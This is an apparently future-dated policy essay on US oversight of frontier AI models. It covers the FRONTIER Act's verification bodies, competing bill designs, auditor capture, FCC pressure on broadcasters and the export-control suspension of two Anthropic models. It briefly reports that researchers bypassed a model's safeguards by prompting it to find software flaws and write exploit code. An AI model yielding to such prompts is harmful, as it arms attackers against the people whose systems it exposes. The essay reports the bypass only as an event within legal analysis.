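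These minimum requirements could narrow the gap between the two IVOs in the example if the under secretary prescribed a way to estimate probabilities. Otherwise each IVO may use its own approved method, and a developer can hire the one whose method tends to produce lower estimates.

"Adequate to ensure" is a demanding standard. Brundage and colleagues think the more reliable kinds of AI audit are not yet feasible, so a strict official might license nobody. Then the largest developers would never have to hire an IVO, because that duty starts only after the first licence. Even if everything went quickly, the first IVO report could come two years after the law passed, because the under secretary would have six months to write the rules, developers a year to hire an IVO, and the IVO six months to deliver its report.

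An IVO must lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless the IVO had warned of the problem and the developer ignored the warning. There is no similar penalty for rejecting a model whose mitigation was acceptable. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, much as the FDA officials Carpenter describes protect their reputation by waiting for more evidence. But IVOs also have reason to be lenient, because the developer is their customer and the bill protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

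### What happens when a developer fails

A developer can release a model that fails its assessment and keep it on the market throughout the process that follows. The IVO sends its report to the developer and the under secretary at the same time. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO has another seven days to give an opinion on whether that is enough. By the thirtieth day, the developer must send the under secretary its own report, with the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted version of the assessment.

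The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers that fail to hire an IVO, give it access or file these reports. It sets no fine for falling below the standard. The under secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and those rules might make some of the IVO's recommendations binding. But a developer could argue in court that Congress listed the offences and left this one out.

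The government can stop a model only with an emergency order. If an IVO finds that a failure poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, even without a referral. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and is renewable, but the Secretary must justify it in writing. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones can lead to prison.

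The emergency test does not mention benefits, so the Secretary could suspend a model that had passed its assessment if terrorists seemed about to use it. But the second IVO's model, with expected losses twice its benefits, could stay on sale indefinitely if no attack was impending. The bill defines "imminent" as "present or impending", which does little to settle whether a risk that might arise next month or in three years counts.

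Emergency orders would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit would not apply to an official who gave another reason for the restriction. Developers could challenge a final order in court, where a judge could overturn it if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

In return for federal oversight, the bill would stop states from imposing their own disclosure, audit and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risk. This would override most of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still regulate harms to children and how businesses use AI.

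### Rival designs

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, also points out that the FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone, whether an IVO or the government, to decide before release whether to block a model. Sexton wants either CAISI or IVOs to make that decision for every frontier model, as regulators do for drugs, and would raise CAISI's budget to at least $100 million a year. This would settle who decides and what happens if they don't act. But Sexton gives no threshold for the question they would have to answer, "Is this model safe to release?" Sexton also acknowledges that a future White House could abuse the power to block models.

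An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have made testing compulsory without setting a pass mark. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would have had to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme to release an advanced model, or face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Officials would have used the results to propose permanent rules to Congress. The bill's list of harms was broader than California's and included damage to civil liberties and labour markets, so it is one of the few AI bills under which the effect on call-centre workers would have counted.

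In March 2025 OpenAI proposed much less compulsion, with companies working with the federal government voluntarily and getting protection from state laws on frontier models in return. Testing under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, is also voluntary.

Anthropic's position shifted during 2026. In June, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have power to "block or deter" dangerous releases. The proposal covered biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and AI that speeds up AI research. It opposed overriding state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as the proposal itself. In an essay of the same name, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this power to aircraft approval and wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

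In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and that evaluators could certify themselves.

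The draft required the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, noticed that it did not mention the harm of not blocking the model. This looks like the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits and risks but without the risks, although the court would at least have to find an imminent risk first.

Anthropic had some reason to prefer a judge, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models that June. A court hearing makes it harder for officials to punish a company they dislike, but it also takes time, which is a serious problem if the risk is imminent. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary act first and defend the decision later, which seems better suited to emergencies. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked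 AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

| Design | Who tests | Who can block a model | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Department of Energy | Nobody, once the developer has taken part | The model stays off the market until the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed IVOs | The Secretary of Commerce, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | The developer can release the model |
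| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who certify themselves | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The developer can release the model |
| Third Way | CAISI or licensed IVOs | CAISI or IVOs, if the model is not safe to release | The model stays off the market |

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 30, 2026) sets out five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to build better AI, and control over the pace of development. The speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build its successor. Officials could easily apply this limit once they had agreed on what makes a model "much stronger", because the wait would be a set number of days. The limit would not specify what they should look for during the wait or what result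 should extend it.

The proposals got a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Their prospects may improve in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, so a bill could still fail at the White House.

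### Would developers capture the evaluators?

Sexton warns that IVOs could become "rubber stamps" because the companies they assess would pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes a stronger version of this argument about Anthropic's draft, saying that with no licensing, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, a column for accountants, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late unless verification is truly independent and companies keep records as they go.

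The best evidence on this comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found in a 2013 study that these auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. For a random group of plants, the regulator assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants polluted less.

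The FRONTIER Act includes the rechecks, since the under secretary can order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. But the developer still picks its IVO. Assigning IVOs by lottery would be simple, though at first there may be too few of them for this to make much difference. Rechecking would also work less well than in Gujarat, where a second reading of a chimney's emissions could expose a false one. Two honest estimates of the chance of a catastrophe may differ, so a discrepancy alone wouldn't show that the first estimate was dishonest.

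Defenders of the bill can reply that the alternatives also have problems. CAISI, for example, would not depend on developers for money, but it would answer to politicians who may favour one company over another. And the bill's heaviest duties apply only to the largest developers, so it does not look much like Stigler's idea of regulation, in which established companies use the law to keep out newcomers. Anthropic's draft is better evidence of attempted capture. By Carpenter and Moss's test, it shows a company working for a rule that would protect it, but not that any policy has moved in its favour.

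### Asking a court instead

On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal, they want a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cite the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity. The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice.

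"Unfair" is as open as "in the public interest", and California's courts disagree about how to apply it in consumer cases. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge doing this would be in the same position as the two IVOs, but without a licensed method. Other courts require the plaintiff to tie the unfairness to a policy in an existing law, much as the Supreme Court does with "public interest". That would probably favour the companies, because SB 53 requires them to disclose catastrophic risks but does not forbid them to take any.

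The nonprofits may not get that far, because since 2004 private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property as a result of the unfair practice. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let an organisation count staff time spent responding to such a practice as a loss. The nonprofits could make the same argument, but it would rest on the resources they had spent rather than on the danger to the public.

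## Broad discretion as leverage, 2025 to 2026: broadcasters and AI developers

On September 15, 2025, the comedian Jimmy Kimmel said on ABC that President Trump's supporters were trying to score political points from the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Two days later, Brendan Carr, the FCC's Republican chairman, said on a podcast that the agency could deal with Kimmel "the easy way or the hard way". Carr said stations carrying the programme risked fines or the loss of their licences. Within hours Nexstar, which owns many ABC affiliates, dropped the show, and ABC suspended it until September 23. Nexstar was waiting for the FCC to approve its $6.2 billion purchase of another broadcaster, Tegna.

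The remarks, the pending purchase and the suspension are all on record. The claim that the remarks caused the suspension is an inference, though the timing makes it a reasonable one. Nexstar said that it had decided alone and had not spoken to the FCC beforehand, and Carr denied threatening ABC's licences. But Carr made the remarks on a podcast, so they could have influenced Nexstar without any direct contact.

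Broadcasters had also seen Paramount, the owner of CBS, pay $16 million in July 2025 to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought over the editing of a CBS interview. About three weeks later the FCC approved Paramount's $8 billion merger with Skydance, which had promised to appoint an ombudsman to review complaints of bias.

In April 2026 FCC staff ordered Disney, ABC's owner, to apply early to renew all its station licences, none of which was due for renewal before 2028. The FCC may demand this if it regards an early application as "essential to the proper conduct of a hearing or investigation". Stations can keep broadcasting while their applications are pending, so Disney lost nothing immediately. But the order opened every licence to objections, and the FCC has no deadline for deciding.

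### The agency's legal argument

A month later, the FCC (2026) issued a staff notice reminding all broadcasters of their public-interest duties. Its argument starts from the scarcity of broadcast frequencies, as in *NBC v. United States*. Television stations pay nothing for their frequencies, although auctions of similar frequencies have raised billions of dollars. In exchange, Congress made broadcasters public trustees, and courts have let the FCC consider their programmes when it decides on licences.

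This is a fair account of the precedents, apart from its emphasis, since the notice cites the ban on censorship only in a footnote.

The FCC listed its possible responses to a failing station: enforcement action such as a fine, a short or conditional renewal, an early renewal, or a hearing. It was much less clear about what counts as failing, saying, for example, that stations must avoid conduct that "undermines the public trust". The notice cites two past cases that went to a hearing, but neither would help a station manager decide whether to broadcast a comedian, because one involved a radio contest that killed a contestant and the other a station that had been silent for long periods.

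Olivia Trusty, another Republican commissioner, had tried to be more specific that April in a speech to broadcasters, *Finding the Angel of the Public Interest* (2026). She listed what she called "well-defined elements" of the standard: stations must caption programmes, identify sponsors, carry emergency alerts and limit advertising during children's programmes, and they may not take secret payments to play songs. Two officials could check a station against most of these requirements and agree on whether it had met them.

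But Trusty's list also included serving local needs and not knowingly distorting the news, which require much more judgement. She called the duties "more than a checklist" and preferred "trust but verify" to bright-line rules. Carr had used news distortion, the least definite item on her list, to threaten stations over a comedy programme.

### Is the standard at fault, or the loss of independence?

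Anna Gomez, the FCC's only Democrat, objected that the agency had neither the authority nor the constitutional right to punish broadcasters for speech the government dislikes. She expected any attempt to revoke a licence over Kimmel to fail in court. But she argued that the threat alone puts pressure on a company, especially one with business pending before the FCC, because a station cannot exist without its licence.

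Critics disagree about what caused the abuse. Harold Feld of the advocacy group Public Knowledge blames the FCC's loss of independence, while Thomas Hazlett blames the public-interest standard. Congress gave the commissioners fixed terms and limited each party to a bare majority of seats, so that no president could easily direct them. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent regulators to submit their significant rules to the White House for review, and that December Carr told senators that the FCC was not formally independent.

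Earlier cases offer some support for both Feld and Hazlett. In 1972 President Nixon privately predicted trouble for the *Washington Post* when its television licences came up for renewal, and people connected with him soon challenged the licences of its Florida stations. The FCC, then more independent, let the *Post* keep them, which supports Feld. But the company spent more than $1 million on legal fees defending them, which supports Hazlett, as does the Federal Radio Commission's treatment of socialist and trade-union stations in the 1920s.

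Both are probably partly right. Independence makes officials less likely to carry out a president's threat, and a narrower standard gives them less to threaten with. If license renewal had depended only on the checkable items in Trusty's speech, Carr could still have said the same things about Kimmel, but Nexstar's lawyers could have ignored him.

### An executive order that disclaims licensing

No federal law requires a licence to release an AI model, and Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, did not create such a requirement. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified test of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may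 choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps select.

Trump added that nothing in that part of the order authorised mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. But under another clause, nobody can enforce the order against the government in court.

Critics faulted the order for opposite reasons. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, objected that it relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it provided the basis for a workable system but should have been compulsory. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power.

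### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

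The order was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. The department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security. This one gave no details of the security concern.

Anthropic later explained that Amazon researchers had got around Fable's safeguards. They had prompted the model to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has an interest in this claim, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also called the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

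Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on June 18. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Members of Congress, 2026), they requested the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind the decision. They also asked whether the department had judged other models by the same standard and who would decide when to restore access. One of the four, Jay Obernolte, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July.

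Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company had also promised the government expanded early access to future models, computing power for testing, and prompt reports of serious safeguard failures. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so and no process for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

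Anthropic might have promised much of this even if it had not been trying to get the models back, because it had already worked with government testers for nearly two years and supported a legal power to block unsafe releases.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI never received such a letter, but in late June two White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on June 26, but said this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

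After more testing by CAISI, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to everyone two days later. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source described this as a "green light" from the administration. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" after talks with the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

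Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it. The test and its threshold are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but an official told Axios that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

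| Question | On record | Inferred or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government order Anthropic to withdraw its models? | It required a licence for every foreign user, and Anthropic then switched the models off | Whether officials expected a complete withdrawal |
| Why did it act? | Officials cite their own assessment of the risk | Whether a complaint from Amazon's chief executive, or hostility to Anthropic, played a part |
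| Did OpenAI need permission? | It limited the preview at the government's request | Whether refusing would have brought an order like Anthropic's |
| What did the government ask OpenAI to change? | Altman reported "many changes" | What they were |
| What does the framework require? | It exists, and companies have agreed to it | Which models it covers, and what happens if a test goes badly |

### Security or licensing?

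The government had a serious reason to move quickly. Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model, so anyone who fully defeated Fable's safeguards would have had one of the world's best hacking tools. According to DW, officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including Russia's and China's, could exploit the flaws such a model finds. An ordinary rule takes months to write, and by then an attacker could have copied a great deal of data that nobody can take back.

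Two arguments for secrecy support hiding the test questions, and perhaps the threshold, more than they support hiding who decides, how long they may take and what a developer can do about a bad result. A published test would show foreign governments what American officials think the models can do, and developers could train a model to score just below the threshold. Esposito and Zhang want secret questions but would publish the procedures.

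The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the opposing case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps amount to one because officials now set the standard, choose who gets early access and influence the release date. The centre worries that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a powerful model, though it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026), Adam Thierer argues from the libertarian side that the administration's priority had become "taking down Anthropic".

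That suspicion has some basis, since the Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. But the government also restricted OpenAI, which was on better terms with it, for a similar period. OpenAI's limited preview lasted 13 days, and Anthropic's suspension lasted 18. The government still treated the companies unequally, because OpenAI got a request before its launch and kept some customers, while Anthropic had to withdraw a model people were already using.

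The best evidence for the licensing charge came from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau. At a House hearing in July, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the executive order, according to S&P Global (2026). A developer that heard this would probably not consider the framework optional.

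### How delay does the work of a refusal

Suppose a developer would earn $10 million a day from a new model, and an official asks for a change that would cost the developer $100 million. The developer is certain a court would rule in its favour, but the case would keep the model off the market for 90 days. Going to court would cost $900 million in lost sales, so the developer makes the change, and the official never has to refuse anything or explain the standard to a judge.

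If there were a published test and the developer could prove within five days that it passed, refusing the change would cost $50 million, half as much as agreeing to it. The official would have the same legal power but would lose most of the leverage.

Uncertainty adds to the pressure, because a developer that does not know the threshold has to ask officials early and repeatedly, and cannot tell whether a request is a condition of release or a suggestion. Semafor noted before the August meeting that companies that had not been briefed on the framework had to consider joining it without knowing the terms.

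Companies have even more to lose by resisting officials they deal with repeatedly. A company that would gain from a fight over one model will still need the same officials' goodwill for the next one a few months later. Nexstar was in a similar position, with one large purchase pending and many licences to renew. This may also be why the September request not to share models with Britain's AISI worked without any formal order.

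Public checks are weak because a company that gives in has little reason to complain afterwards, and without a written decision outsiders can't compare its treatment with a rival's. The record looks much the same whether an honest official demanded a sensible safeguard or a corrupt one demanded a favour. Levine and Forrence's "slack", the room officials have to act without effective public monitoring, is greatest here.

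Broadcasting officials could at least point to a licence and a statute. But Carr targeted a comedian's remarks, while the Commerce Department's stated concern was what a model could do. A security agency may have good reasons to restrict a capability, but it is much harder to think of a good reason for the FCC to police jokes about the president's supporters.

### Is answering a question an export?

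The Commerce Department can require a licence only to export something the export laws cover. A user in Toronto who sends Fable a question receives an answer but not the model's weights. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that in 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress is considering a bill that would let the department control remote access, which suggests that some legislators think the department lacks that power now.

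Foreign users inside the United States raise a further problem, because showing them controlled technology can count as exporting it to their countries, but only if the technology is "released". Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a chatbot's answer does not release the model, and that potential access alone has not counted in the past.

The department would probably point to distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds that programmers can also, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving a foreigner the program as releasing its source code.

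The letter was also unusually broad. One of the two provisions it cited covers military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown calls this unprecedented but accepts that the risk of foreign intelligence services using the models had some factual basis.

Under *Loper Bright*, a judge would decide independently what "export" means, which probably hurts the department's case. But Congress exempted these controls from the ordinary law for challenging agencies, so a plaintiff has to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, and Lutnick lifted the controls a week later.

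### What the First Amendment would require

A new statute could solve the export problem, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. The FCC's scarcity argument would not help much, because releasing one AI model does not prevent anybody from releasing another.

Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech. Court rulings on computer code have been mixed. In 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco held that export licences for encryption code were an unconstitutional restraint on speech because officials had almost unlimited discretion, but it later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the ban was aimed at what the program did and not at any idea it expressed. A limit on a model's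 hacking ability looks more like the second case, while a rule about how a chatbot discusses the president would look like plain censorship.

Vagle argues that a licensing system should include First Amendment protections whichever way courts answer the question. The Supreme Court set out such protections against film censorship in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to decide within a short, fixed time, and to stop a film, he had to go to court and carry the burden of proof. In a 1988 case about newspaper racks on city streets, the Court struck down a mayor's power to refuse permits for any reason he thought necessary. The justices reasoned that without stated limits on that power, publishers would censor themselves, and judges could not tell a legitimate refusal from one meant to punish a publisher.

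If courts extended these rules to AI models, a licensing law would need explicit criteria, a deadline and prompt review, far more than the "intelligible principle" the Constitution requires elsewhere. A secret threshold would be hard to defend. Informal pressure has limits too. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court held unanimously that a regulator may not coerce companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf. Enforcing that limit requires a lawsuit, however, and ABC did not file one.

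The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Thorlin (2026) concludes in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Export rules already exempt software widely available to the public. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. To be effective, officials would have to block publication beforehand, the kind of restraint American courts are least willing to allow.
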